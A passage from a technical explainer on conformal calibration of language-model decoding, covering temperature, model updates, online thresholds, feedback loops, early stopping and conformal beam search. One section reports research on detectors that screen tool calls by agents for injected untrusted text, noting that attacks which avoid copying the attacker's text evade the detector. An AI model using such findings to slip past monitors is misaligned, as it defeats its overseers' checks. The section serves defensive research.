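Suppose a question has four possible answers, with the same probabilities as the tokens in the first temperature example: 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 at temperature 1, and about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5. The top answer is the same at both temperatures and is no more likely to be correct at 0.5.

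- A system that requires an unadjusted probability of at least 0.6 declines the question at both temperatures.
- A system that applies the same threshold to adjusted probabilities declines at temperature 1 and answers at 0.5.
- A system that draws ten samples and requires seven to agree on an answer gives the top answer 17 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 61 percent of the time at 0.5.

Lowering the temperature therefore makes the last two systems answer more questions on which the model is uncertain. If their thresholds stay the same, their error rates can rise even though their text becomes more predictable.

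Prediction sets built from samples have a different problem, since they can contain only answers the system has drawn. If the third answer is correct, ten samples include it 80 percent of the time at temperature 1 but only 47 percent of the time at 0.5.

Temperature can change which answer is most common. Suppose one opening step has probability 0.40 and leads to answer A, while three others have probability 0.20 each and lead to answer B. At temperature 1, 60 percent of samples give B. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the most likely opening step more likely, and 57 percent of samples then give A.

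The repair also depends on the score. A user who stored the logits for fixed options can recompute their probabilities at the new temperature without running the model again. Agreement scores require new samples. The log-probability of a whole generated text also requires new samples, even when the user computes it from unadjusted logits, because sampling at a lower temperature produces more probable texts.

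The number of samples matters too. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks a system the same question several times, groups equivalent answers and ranks the groups by frequency. The nonconformity score is the rank of the correct answer. For GPT-4.1 at a 90 percent target, the calibrated threshold was rank 1 on the benchmarks GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), so the prediction set contained only the most frequent answer.

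On these benchmarks, the error rate of the most frequent answer shows the effect of changing the sample count while keeping the threshold. Going from ten samples to one raised that rate from 4.6 to 6.4 percent on GSM8K and from 2.4 to 3.4 percent on TruthfulQA. The confidence intervals overlap, and both systems would still have met the 90 percent target. Mouzouni sampled at temperature 0.7 throughout, so these results do not measure the effect of temperature.

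### Tool-call thresholds under new attacks and models

Rahman and colleagues tested frozen thresholds on attacks against tool-using agents. Their detector scores each field of a tool call by how much untrusted text seems to have influenced it, and the system allows fields that score at or below a threshold. They calibrated the thresholds under one set of conditions and applied them to eight others with different attacks or models. The thresholds were meant to ensure that at most 2 percent of the fields that set an action's target were both corrupted and allowed.

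Separate conformal thresholds for each role a field can play met this budget in all eight conditions and all 20 repetitions, while a single conformal threshold for all fields met it in only 57.5 percent of cases. Separate thresholds without the conformal correction also met it every time, so separating thresholds by role explains the robustness better than the conformal correction does.

After recalibration on the new conditions, the conformal thresholds for each role met the budget in 97.5 percent of cases, slightly less often than the frozen thresholds. Recalibration can loosen a threshold as well as tighten it. With the frozen thresholds, the system had let through no corrupted target fields but had blocked or altered 30.6 percent of harmless fields. The new thresholds probably used more of the 2 percent budget, and random variation pushed a few over it. Without the conformal correction,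 recalibrated thresholds met the budget only 89.4 percent of the time.

In another test, Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three groups of tools and applied the thresholds to a fourth, for 24 combinations of model and tool group. The separate conformal thresholds met the budget in all 24, and a single conformal threshold met it in 12. They call these results "empirical budget compliance" and reserve the word "certificate" for thresholds calibrated under the conditions in which the system runs.

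When attacks avoided copying the attacker's text, the detector separated corrupted from clean target fields worse than chance. With a single threshold fixed on the old attacks, the share of all target fields that were both corrupted and allowed averaged 4.8 percent and reached 60 percent in the worst case. Recalibrating with a separate threshold for each role reduced the average to 0.04 percent, but the system then blocked or altered 84 percent of harmless fields. The method changed along with the calibration data, so recalibration may not explain the whole reduction.

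Gradual change did less damage than the usual bound allows. When Rahman and colleagues slowly added noise to the detector, a fixed threshold for each role stayed within the 2 percent budget until the total variation distance reached about 0.41. At that distance, the bound allows 43 percent. All these experiments replay recorded tool calls, so they do not show what an agent would do after the system blocked a call.

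### Updated agents and hosted models

A company that offers a model through an API can change the model's weights, hidden instructions or sampling defaults without telling users. Mouzouni's method requires only API access, so outside users can apply it to such a model. The method's main output is a reliability level, which is the number of calibration questions whose most frequent answer is correct, divided by n + 1.

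On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 had a reliability level of 94.6 percent and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano had 89.8 percent. If a provider switched requests from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.1-nano, a user who still relied on the 94.6 percent figure would overstate reliability by about five points. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-4.1-nano's level was 66.5 percent.

Mouzouni writes that updating the agent between calibration and deployment breaks exchangeability, and recommends periodic recalibration on fresh data. He also proves that coverage holds however biased the agent is, but this theorem applies only if the agent stays fixed, not if a provider replaces it after calibration. The weighted version he suggests for shifts in the questions doesn't solve this problem either, because its weights only compare how common each question is in calibration and deployment, and an update can change the answers to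 the same questions.

He treats the reliability level as a property of a model together with its temperature, decoding strategy and optional features such as extended thinking. To illustrate, he ran GPT-5 mini without extended thinking and got larger prediction sets than with GPT-4.1 on all five benchmarks. But this compares two models, and isolating the effect of extended thinking would have required running GPT-5 mini both with and without it.

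His experiments stored every API response so that repeated runs would reproduce the results at no cost. This is good practice for research, but a user who recalibrates through such a cache will get the old responses, and therefore the old threshold, even if the model has since changed.

### Updating the threshold online

If a system learns soon after each output whether it was acceptable, it can adjust its threshold continuously. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) combines this with weights that favour earlier prompts similar to the current one. Each output has a risk between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's estimate of the probability that it is toxic. The threshold is an upper estimate of the next output's risk, and the system abstains or asks for review when that estimate is high.

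1. An encoder turns the new prompt into a vector.
2. Each earlier prompt in a recent pool gets a weight that falls with its distance from the new prompt, much as in the nearest-neighbour method for next-token sets.
3. If the new prompt is far from the earlier ones, the method shifts weight to the most recent prompts, whatever their topic.
4. The threshold is a weighted quantile of the earlier risks at the current miscoverage level αₜ.
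5. Once the true risk is known, the method updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the risk exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the level by 0.018 and a non-miss raises it by 0.002. Lowering the level raises the next threshold. After six misses in a row from the start, the level is below zero. The threshold is then infinite, so the next output cannot be a miss.

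This keeps the level between −γ and 1 + γ. Since the level reflects the running difference between allowed and actual misses, that difference is also bounded. With α₁ = α = 0.10, the miss rate over T outputs differs from 10 percent by at most (0.9 + γ)/(Tγ), which is 4.6 points after 1,000 outputs and about half a point after 10,000. Opoku and Banahene take this result from earlier work by Gibbs and Candès. It holds for any data, exchangeable or not, even if the weights are useless.

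### The long-run average and the next output

A long-run guarantee gives little assurance about any particular output. A method that repeatedly chose an infinite threshold nine times and then a threshold no output could satisfy would have a miss rate of exactly 10 percent, but every tenth output would be certain to miss. Misses can also cluster after a change. Over a window of K outputs, the miss rate exceeds α by the fall in the level divided by Kγ. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a miss rate of 20 percent over 120 outputs requires the level to fall by 0.24, which can happen if it rose during an earlier easy period.

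Opoku and Banahene also bound the probability that the next output is a miss. The bound is the sum of the current level αₜ, the weighted average distance between the risk distributions of earlier prompts and the new one, and a term for sampling error. In their experiment on MMLU, the weighted calibration data had an average effective sample size of 375, which gives a sampling term of about 11.5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. With αₜ = 0.10, the bound is therefore already 21.5 percent without any drift, and in practice nobody knows the distances. So they describe the bound as a structural statement rather than a certificate.

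The bound for the next output also assumes that prompts with the same vector always have the same risk distribution. A new model version breaks this assumption. The prompt vectors stay the same, so neither the weights nor the method's measure of prompt drift changes. Only the online update responds, and it does so after misses have occurred.

### Drift-aware weights against a short window

Opoku and Banahene compared their weights with a much simpler method, which uses the online update but calibrates on the most recent outputs with equal weights. They set its window to the length of the recent window in PromptShift-CRC and also tried several other lengths. The model and its decoding settings stayed fixed while the prompts changed.

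On five simulated streams, a fixed threshold covered 33 percent of outputs against a 90 percent target, while every method with the online update came within two percentage points of the target. In the first 150 outputs after each change, PromptShift-CRC missed 9.0 percent and the short window missed 8.8 percent. Removing the online update from PromptShift-CRC raised its miss rate to 21.4 percent, so most of the method's benefit comes from the update.

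In a test with real text, GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts ordered by toxicity to create abrupt changes. The table gives the miss rates after these changes.

| Method | Misses in the first 150 outputs after a change |
|---|---|
| Unchanged threshold | 14.4% |
| Recent window without online updates | 11.4% |
| Short window with online updates | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.5% |
| Longest window with online updates | 9.3% |

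The shortest window worked best on the simulated streams and the longest on this one. PromptShift-CRC's main practical advantage is that it was never the worst choice and outperformed a window chosen on other data in four of five comparisons, though by at most half a point. DtACI, a method that runs several step sizes at once, did as well or better in most settings without using prompt similarity.

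On MMLU, the comparison could not distinguish the methods. The small model tested made confident errors in every subject area, so the 90th percentile of risk stayed between 0.955 and 0.980. The unchanged threshold worked as well as the others, but at least 99.9 percent of answers would have gone to review.

All the online methods require the true risk of each output. If reviewers judge a random tenth of outputs, the system can update on those alone, but it will take about ten times as many outputs to adapt to a change.

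### Testing whether exchangeability has been lost

Online updating adjusts the threshold whether or not the policy has changed. To decide when to recalibrate, a user can run a sequential test, which works like a series of bets against exchangeability that are fair if the data are exchangeable.

A running capital starts at 1 and changes each time a reviewer judges a new output. The output's nonconformity score is ranked among all the scores so far, including those from calibration. If it lands in the top tenth, the capital doubles; otherwise, the capital is multiplied by 8/9. If the scores are exchangeable, the new one lands in the top tenth with probability 0.10, whatever the earlier ranks were (randomisation makes this exact when scores tie or their number is not a multiple of ten). The average factor is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the capital does not grow on average.

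By Ville's inequality, capital with this property reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, however long the test runs. The user can therefore check after every output and raise an alarm if the capital reaches 20, with a false-alarm probability of at most 5 percent.

Small losses of coverage take many more judged outputs to detect than large ones. If a change sends 20 percent of new scores into the top tenth, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 67 judged outputs. At 30 percent, it takes about 24. At 15 percent, it takes nearly 800, though a bet designed for 15 percent would need only about 245.

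Users can also test for changes in the policy without labels. At calibration, they store a supply of outputs for a fixed set of prompts. Each day, they sample the same prompts again and compare the length of each new output with that of a stored output for the same prompt that has not been used before. If the policy is unchanged, the new output is longer half the time on average, with ties broken at random. Because the prompts are fixed, a persistent departure from one half suggests that the policy has changed. The test cannot show whether coverage has fallen, and detecting a change that does not affect length requires a different measurement, such as the log-probability of the text.

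### What recalibration costs

At α = 0.10, nine scores are enough to make the threshold finite, but too few for a guarantee that holds with 95 percent confidence for the particular calibration set. Under the confidence bound that Salem and colleagues use, that guarantee requires at least 29 answered questions if there are no errors, or 46 if there is one. If the allowed error rate is 1 percent, the minimum is 299 with no errors.

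Moving Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, to ARC Challenge shows the effect of additional labels. With the old MMLU-Pro threshold, the model answered 28.8 percent of the ARC questions. Thresholds calibrated only on new ARC data gave these results.

| New labelled questions | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 27.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% |
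| 250 | 68.2% |
| 500 | 70.4% |

Salem and colleagues conclude that a few hundred labelled examples are enough after a change of template. Mouzouni suggests 50 to 100 quick human checks, in which a reviewer confirms or rejects the most frequent answer. With 50 checks, the measured reliability of a system that is right 95 percent of the time varies by about three points either way, which makes it hard to distinguish from a system that is right 90 percent of the time. His experiments used between 82 and 500 calibration questions. Sampling costs less than careful labelling. His high estimate for 20 samples per question from GPT-4.1, across all five benchmarks, was $168.

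Recalibration can be impossible for rare cases. Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 credential fields across all six models. That was too few to certify a 1 percent budget for credentials alone, so they calibrated credentials together with other high-risk fields. The guarantee applies to the combined group.

Errors in the calibration labels also distort the threshold. When Salem and colleagues randomly flipped 5 percent of the labels, Qwen3-4B answered 56.6 percent of questions instead of 84.9 percent, and at 10 percent it answered only 8.5 percent. Most of its confident answers were correct, so random flips mainly marked correct answers as wrong, which made the threshold stricter. A grader that consistently accepts wrong answers would make the threshold too permissive.

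### What to record at calibration

A calibration record should let someone else reproduce the policy and decide what a later change requires. It should include α, the threshold, the number of examples, the type of guarantee and the entries in the table. Reference answers save most of the labelling after a change to the model or sampler, because new outputs can be compared with them automatically instead of being judged by people.

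| Entry in the record | What to redo if it changes |
|---|---|
| Model version, weight precision and reasoning mode | Generate new outputs and score them |
| Prompt template, including hidden instructions and worked examples | Generate new outputs and score them |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k, length limit and stopping rule | Generate new outputs, unless the score uses unadjusted probabilities of fixed options |
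| Number of samples per prompt | Draw more samples, or use a random subset of the stored ones if the number falls |
| Filters and fallbacks | Generate new outputs and score them |
| Score formula and rule for grouping equivalent answers | Recompute the scores from stored outputs and probabilities |
| Grading guideline, and the version of any model used as a grader | Grade the stored outputs again |
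| Source and dates of the prompts | Collect and label new prompts, or reweight the old ones if the density ratio is known |

The provider of a hosted model may not disclose the exact version or every setting. In that case, the record should include the date, the model name returned by the API and the outputs for the fixed prompts, so the user can test for unannounced changes.

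## Decoders whose threshold changes their own output

Recalibration works when the user changes a setting, collects new outputs and then keeps the policy fixed. In a decoder such as COFT, each new threshold changes the policy, so on-policy calibration needs outputs generated with the threshold the user is still trying to find.

Engineers who set safety margins for robots have the same problem. A robot with a wider margin takes a different path and other robots react to it differently, which changes the prediction errors used to set the margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both describe this as a circular dependence. Both methods run the system with a fixed margin, compute a new margin from the results, and repeat.

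### Repeated recalibration

In the easy/hard example, the deployed policy produced 60 percent hard prefixes whatever the threshold was. Suppose instead that a higher threshold, which lets through more tokens, leads the model into hard prefixes more often. Let the share of hard prefixes be

h(q) = 0.35 + q/2,

where q is the threshold. The old threshold of 0.5 still gives 60 percent hard prefixes and 70 percent coverage. For any threshold of at least 0.5, all misses follow hard prefixes and coverage is 1 − h(q)(1 − q).

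Recalibrating on these rollouts raises the threshold to 0.833, which would give 90 percent coverage if the text stayed the same. But the higher threshold also raises the share of hard prefixes to 76.7 percent, so coverage is only 87.2 percent. The table shows how the process continues with unlimited data in each round.

| Threshold | Hard prefixes | Deployed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 60.0% | 70.0% |
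| 0.833 | 76.7% | 87.2% |
| 0.870 | 78.5% | 89.8% |
| 0.873 | 78.6% | 90.0% |

The threshold settles near 0.873, where recalibrating on the rollouts returns the same threshold that produced them. Coverage falls short in every earlier round because the calibration rollouts come from the previous policy rather than the new one. The shortfall is at most the total variation distance between the two policies' output distributions, which here is half the change in the threshold. If the threshold moves by less than 0.01, coverage falls short by at most half a percentage point.

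With a finite sample, the threshold never settles exactly. At 1,000 rollouts per round, sampling noise typically moves it by 0.01 to 0.02 between rounds, which lowers coverage by at most about one percentage point.

### When the threshold does not settle

Whether the process settles depends on the ratio of the change in the new threshold to a small change in the old one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this ratio the closed-loop gain and requires it to be below 1. In the example, the gain is about 0.08 near the final threshold, so each round removes more than nine tenths of the remaining error. The gain is larger when few scores lie near the threshold, because the threshold must then move further to correct a small change in the miss rate.

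A user can estimate the gain by collecting rollouts at two nearby thresholds, recalibrating on each set, and dividing the difference between the new thresholds by the difference between the old ones.

A fallback rule could prevent recalibration from settling on a threshold even when safe thresholds exist. Suppose that below a threshold of 0.8 the filter often rejects every token and the fallback writes odd text, so 70 percent of prefixes are hard, while at 0.8 or above only 30 percent are. Recalibration then alternates forever between a threshold of 0.857, which gives 95.7 percent coverage, and one of 0.667, which gives 76.7 percent. No threshold reproduces itself when recalibrated, yet every threshold from 0.8 upwards gives at least 94 percent coverage.

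*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) reduces this kind of overshooting by moving the threshold only part of the way towards its new value. If a change of 0.10 in one direction causes a change of 0.125 in the other, moving halfway reduces the response to 0.0125. This doesn't help when the response is in the same direction as the original change and larger, because it is still larger than the original change after moving halfway.

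### Coverage at a performative equilibrium

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it predicts. A bank's lending rule, for example, affects who takes on debt and therefore who defaults. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies coverage at an equilibrium, where the predictor is already the best one for the data it produces.

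A number L bounds the strength of the feedback, meaning that moving the predictor by a distance x changes the data distribution by at most Lx in total variation. If L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee, for every system with that L, both the target coverage at equilibrium and prediction sets that sometimes exclude an answer.

The proof compares two systems in which a forecaster predicts the probability of a yes/no outcome. The true probability is, say, one percentage point above the forecast in the first system and one point below it in the second. The two look almost the same at any given forecast, but repeated retraining moves the first to 99 percent and the second to 1 percent. A set containing only "yes" is right for the first and wrong for the second. The two could be told apart with a larger sample, but the difference used in the proof can then be made smaller than one point.

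If L is below 1, a small difference between two systems at a fixed forecast can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − L) at equilibrium. In the worst case, the data needed to keep excess miscoverage below a given level therefore grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9. A line fitted to Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations puts the sample size needed to keep the excess below two points at about 200 examples without feedback and 525 at L = 0.5. Their sharper method also requires L times the ratio of the loss function's largest to smallest curvature to be below 1, so that retraining converges.

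In this theory, the predictor affects the data but the conformal threshold does not, and the user calibrates the threshold on fresh data after fixing the predictor. In a decoder like COFT, the threshold does affect the data, so the final calibration changes the policy once more and the user must allow for that change.

L also depends on how the user measures distance. Expressing the threshold as a log probability instead of a probability changes L but not the decoder's behavior. The gain at a settled threshold is the same on both scales, so it is a better guide to whether recalibration will converge. The impossibility result concerns the class of all systems with a given L, so a particular decoder with L above 1 may still have a useful threshold.

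### Starting from a safe threshold

In the easy/hard example, users get coverage as low as 70 percent during the early rounds of recalibration. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, avoid this by starting with a threshold that produces no errors and lowering it gradually. For a token filter, this starting threshold would admit every token.

1. Deploy the current threshold and collect n fresh examples.
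2. For each lower threshold, compute its average loss on those examples.
3. Add a margin for sampling error, and a second margin equal to τ times the proposed decrease in the threshold.
4. Deploy the lowest threshold for which the total is at most α.
5. Stop when the decrease is smaller than a preset step.

The second margin allows for the change in the data that the new threshold will cause. The guarantee requires that the loss be monotone and that τ be at least as large as the rate at which the distribution of losses can change with the threshold.

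In the easy/hard example, τ = 0.25 is large enough. With unlimited data, the thresholds are 1, 0.909, 0.884, 0.876 and 0.874, and coverage approaches the 90 percent target from above, at 100, 92.7, 90.8, 90.2 and 90.1 percent. Ordinary recalibration from a threshold of 1 would also stay above 90 percent here, because lowering the threshold makes the text easier. The second margin is necessary when lowering the threshold makes the text harder, as in the fallback example, although the jump there is too steep for any finite τ.

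The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every deployed threshold has an expected loss of at most α, and the final one has an expected loss of at least α − Δα. The user chooses the tolerance Δα, which must be more than twice the sampling margin. With 1,000 rollouts per round, up to 100 rounds and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sampling margin of about 6.2 points, so Δα must exceed 12 points. At α = 0.10, the lower limit would then be below zero and so meaningless. Li and colleagues use tighter inequalities, but each round still needs fresh judged examples.

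The experiments applied the method to credit scoring, with simulated applicants who changed their features in response to the threshold. Each round used 2,000 examples, with α = 0.30 and a tolerance of 8.2 points. The method kept the risk below its limit whenever τ was large enough, and also for some smaller values of τ. The experiments did not include generated text, for which nobody has measured a suitable τ.

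### Candidates that do not depend on the threshold

Apart from correcting samples drawn from the unfiltered model, the simplest way to avoid the loop is to let the threshold select among texts without affecting how the model generates them. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds sets of complete answers this way. Its decoder repeats the following steps up to a maximum number of samples.

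1. Draw a new answer from the language model, given only the prompt.
2. Reject it if its estimated quality is below λ₂.
3. Reject it if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above λ₁.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the set's confidence score reaches λ₃.

The three thresholds determine which answers the decoder keeps and when it stops, but every answer comes from the same model and the same prompt. The user can therefore draw the maximum number of answers once for each calibration prompt, judge them, and replay the decoder's steps with any thresholds. The replay has the same distribution as a live run.

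Suppose one prompt has five stored answers with quality scores of 0.40, 0.55, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.60, and only the fourth is acceptable. No two answers are similar, and the decoder stops when the quality scores in the set add up to at least 0.9.

| Minimum quality λ₂ | Scores kept | Answers drawn | Acceptable answer in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40, 0.55 | 2 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.55, 0.70 | 4 | Yes |
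| 0.75 | None | 5 | No |

Raising the minimum quality first turns a miss into a success, because the decoder rejects a weak answer and keeps sampling, but raising it further turns the success back into a miss. The loss is therefore not monotone. Quach and colleagues handle this, and the need to choose three thresholds rather than one, with Learn then Test, a testing method described below. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the chosen thresholds give a set that contains an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − ε. If no combination of thresholds passes the tests, the system declines the task or returns a trivial result.

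The thresholds would again affect what the model writes next if the design were changed slightly, so that the prompt for each new answer included the answers accepted so far, perhaps with a request for something different. The stored batch would then represent only answers written under the thresholds used to generate it.

### Stopping a reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A calibrated stopping rule can end the chain early to save computation. *Thought calibration* (2025) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, and ends the chain when the probe's score reaches a threshold.

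The threshold sets where the trace ends but doesn't change the text before that point, so one full-length trace shows where every threshold would have stopped. The answer depends on the stopping point, so the user also needs the model's answer at each possible stopping point. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) counts the computation these provisional answers require when it compares stopping rules, then deploys the rule that uses the least computation among those that pass a risk test. Replaying the full trace reproduces each threshold's result exactly only if the provisional answers are kept out of the trace as it continues.

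The calibration traces must run to their full length. If an earlier rule stopped them when the probe's score reached 0.8, the user can evaluate a threshold of 0.7 but not 0.9, because the later text is missing.

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a rule for stopping when a model seems too uncertain to answer. The method measures the density of words that express uncertainty at regular intervals in each trace and calibrates on the trace's largest score, as in a whole-rollout guarantee. The rule then stops on at most a chosen share of well-posed questions, such as 5 percent.

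All these guarantees no longer hold if the policy changes. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) proposes a rule that needs no calibration set. The rule accumulates evidence within each trace, much as the earlier test of exchangeability accumulates betting capital, and stops when there is enough to accept or reject the current answer. Its guarantee assumes that the bets are fair when the hypothesis being tested is true, instead of assuming exchangeability with past traces.

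### Early-exit decoding

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. To save computation, an early-exit decoder chooses the next token at an intermediate layer if its confidence there reaches a threshold. This threshold changes the text that follows, unlike the threshold for stopping a reasoning trace.

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) identifies two ways the threshold can change the decoder's output. The intermediate layer where the decoder stops may choose a different token from the full model. Later tokens also depend on the hidden states of earlier ones. Skipped layers don't compute these states, so the decoder copies the last available state into them.

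Copying did little harm in Schuster and colleagues' experiments with an eight-layer news summarisation model. When the decoder exited only at layers whose prediction already matched the full model's, ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, fell from 38.32 to 38.24. The decoder used only 1.53 layers per token on average. Changing a token did more damage, especially near the beginning, where more text follows it. They therefore used a threshold that starts strict and becomes more lenient as the text gets longer.

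A stored run of the full model cannot show what the early-exit decoder would have written at a given threshold, so the user has to run the decoder at that threshold.

*Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) updates its threshold during decoding. After each sentence, it records the shallow layer's confidence for every token and whether the shallow and full models agree, then fits a statistical model to all the records so far and chooses a new threshold. This is practical because the method needs no human labels. However, the records come from sentences written under different thresholds, and the rank argument does not apply to such a mixture, so conformal calibration gives no guarantee for the resulting threshold.

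### Testing a fixed list of thresholds

The loop disappears if the user lists the candidate thresholds in advance and tests each one on rollouts generated with that threshold, because each candidate then defines a complete policy before data collection begins. *Learn then Test* (2021) provides the statistical method, which treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests and works with any underlying model.

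1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. Run the decoder with each setting on independent calibration prompts and measure the average loss.
3. For each setting, test the hypothesis that its true expected loss is above the limit. The p-value is an upper limit on the probability of a result this good if the hypothesis is true.
4. Correct for the number of tests, so that the probability of certifying any unsafe setting is at most δ.
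5. Choose any certified setting, such as the cheapest, or use a fallback if none passes.

The loss does not have to be monotone in the threshold. The user can also reuse the same prompts for every setting, with new rollouts for each, because standard corrections allow the tests to depend on one another.

The Bonferroni correction tests each setting at level δ divided by the number of settings. The documentation for MAPIE, a software library for conformal prediction, describes it as valid for any relation between setting and risk but generally conservative. Fixed-sequence testing tests the settings in a preset order, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. It can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. If the user doesn't know a good order, MAPIE can learn one from separate data.

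In the version of the easy/hard example where the threshold affects the text, the user could test 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and so on. With a 10 percent limit on misses, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 rollouts per setting, an exact binomial test certifies a setting if it has at most 84 misses. The true miss rate is 8.0 percent at 0.90 and 9.5 percent at 0.88, so the procedure most often ends at 0.90, with 92 percent coverage. This takes about 6,000 judged rollouts. A Bonferroni correction for ten settings allows only about 75 misses, so the procedure more often ends at 0.92.

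The method also works in the fallback example, where recalibration alternated forever. A user testing downwards from 0.98 would certify 0.80, where the miss rate is 6 percent, but not 0.78, where it is 15.4 percent. Recalibrating at the chosen threshold does not need to return the same threshold, because the test measures each policy's miss rate directly.

Schuster and colleagues calibrate early-exit decoding this way. They test thresholds from strict to lenient, and if the first fails, they run the full model for every token. One of their losses measures how much the early-exit text differs from the full model's text, so it requires no labels. A guarantee on this loss does not ensure that the text is correct, because an early-exit summary that matches a false summary from the full model has zero loss.

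With a tolerance of 0.25 on this loss and δ = 0.05, the best confidence measure used an average of 2.6 of the eight layers for summarization, 1.8 for translation and 1.0 for short answers. Generation was 2.6, 2.8 and 1.9 times as fast as with the full model, respectively. At a stricter tolerance of 0.1, summarization used 5.7 layers and was 1.4 times as fast.

### Calibrating one step at a time

A threshold applied at step t cannot affect the prefix at that step, so if each step has its own threshold, the user can calibrate them in order. The first threshold depends only on the prompts. The user freezes it, generates first tokens with it, calibrates the second threshold on the resulting contexts, and continues.

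Each step needs fresh calibration prompts. If the user reuses the same prompts, the first threshold depends on their scores but not on the deployed prompt's score, so the calibration prompts and the deployed prompt are no longer exchangeable.

With nine calibration prompts and a target of 90 percent coverage, the first threshold is the largest of the nine scores, so all nine correct tokens pass. The deployed prompt's correct first token fails one time in ten. Suppose the text goes wrong only when that token fails, and that the correct second token then has a higher score than any seen in calibration.

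If the second calibration reuses the same nine prompts, none of its texts have gone wrong. The deployed prompt misses at step two whenever its first token failed, and a tenth of the time otherwise, so its miss rate at that step is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 percent. If the second calibration uses nine fresh prompts and the first threshold stays fixed, a text is as likely to have gone wrong in calibration as in deployment, and the miss rate is exactly 10 percent.

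The difference is smaller in a large sample. With 999 reused prompts, 99 (9.9 percent) fail at the first step, almost the deployed rate. But each later threshold also depends on the same prompts, and the rank argument no longer bounds the combined effect.

This approach needs fresh prompts at each step, so at 1,000 prompts per step, a 256-token rollout would require 256,000. Sharing a threshold across blocks of eight positions, as COFT does, would reduce the number of calibrations to 32, but each threshold would then affect later positions in its own block. Calibrating in order is more practical for a system with a few large stages. *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (2024) develops such methods for search systems that first retrieve documents and then rank them.

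### Conformal beam search

Beam search extends several partial sequences in parallel and normally keeps a fixed number of the most probable ones. *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2024) replaces the fixed number with a separate threshold for each step and calibrates all the thresholds on one set of correct sequences. Better sequences get higher confidence scores, so the search keeps the sequences that score above the threshold.

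Calibration starts by scoring the first token of every correct sequence. The user sets the threshold at the kth lowest score, where k is (N + 1)α rounded down and N is the number of sequences. The user then removes the sequence with that score and all sequences with lower scores, and repeats these steps on the next token with the remaining sequences.

With 99 sequences and α = 0.10, the first three steps remove 10, 9 and 8 sequences. The probability that a new correct sequence passes all three is 1 − 27/100 = 73 percent, slightly above 0.9³ = 72.9 percent. In general, coverage after L steps is at least (1 − α)^L.

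The user removes sequences instead of collecting fresh prompts. In the nine-prompt example, the prompt that set the threshold stayed in the calibration set. Here the user removes the sequence that sets the threshold, so every remaining sequence is strictly above it. The remaining sequences are exchangeable with a new correct sequence that has also passed the threshold. The guarantee at each later step applies only to sequences that passed the earlier steps, so the probabilities multiply.

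The calibration sequences are reference answers, as in CoVeR, so the thresholds cannot change them. The search keeps a correct sequence whenever its own scores pass the thresholds, no matter how many other candidates there are.

Deutschmann and colleagues tested the method on adding integers, with at most five steps, and on predicting the products of chemical reactions, with at most 50.

| Task | Coverage target per step | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Average number of sequences |
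|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 |
| Addition | 98% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 4.8 |
| Addition | 95% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| Reactions | 99.5% | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |
| Reactions | 99% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |

Measured coverage was above the guarantee in every setting. For reactions, an average of 4.1 sequences covered about as many correct answers as an ordinary beam of ten, which covered 69.9 percent. For addition, the method was less efficient and needed an average of 10.4 sequences to match the 96.1 percent coverage of an ordinary beam of five.

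The number of sequences can become very large when the model is inaccurate or the sequences are long. At the stricter setting for reactions, many searches ended with more than 100. Limiting this number would break the guarantee, because better-scoring sequences could displace a correct one that had passed every threshold. Deutschmann and colleagues advise choosing the maximum length from data outside the calibration set, and recommend the method mainly for tasks with one or very few correct answers.

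## Calibrating a filtered sampler from base-model samples

Drawing every calibration sample from the unfiltered model also removes the loop between threshold and text, because the threshold cannot affect those samples. The user must then work out how the filter would change those samples in deployment. This is easiest when the filter only deletes claims from finished text. *Conformal Steering of LLMs via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead filters whole answers, which changes how often the system gives each one, and corrects for this with a density ratio.

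### Deleting claims from finished text

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove doubtful claims after the model has written its answer.

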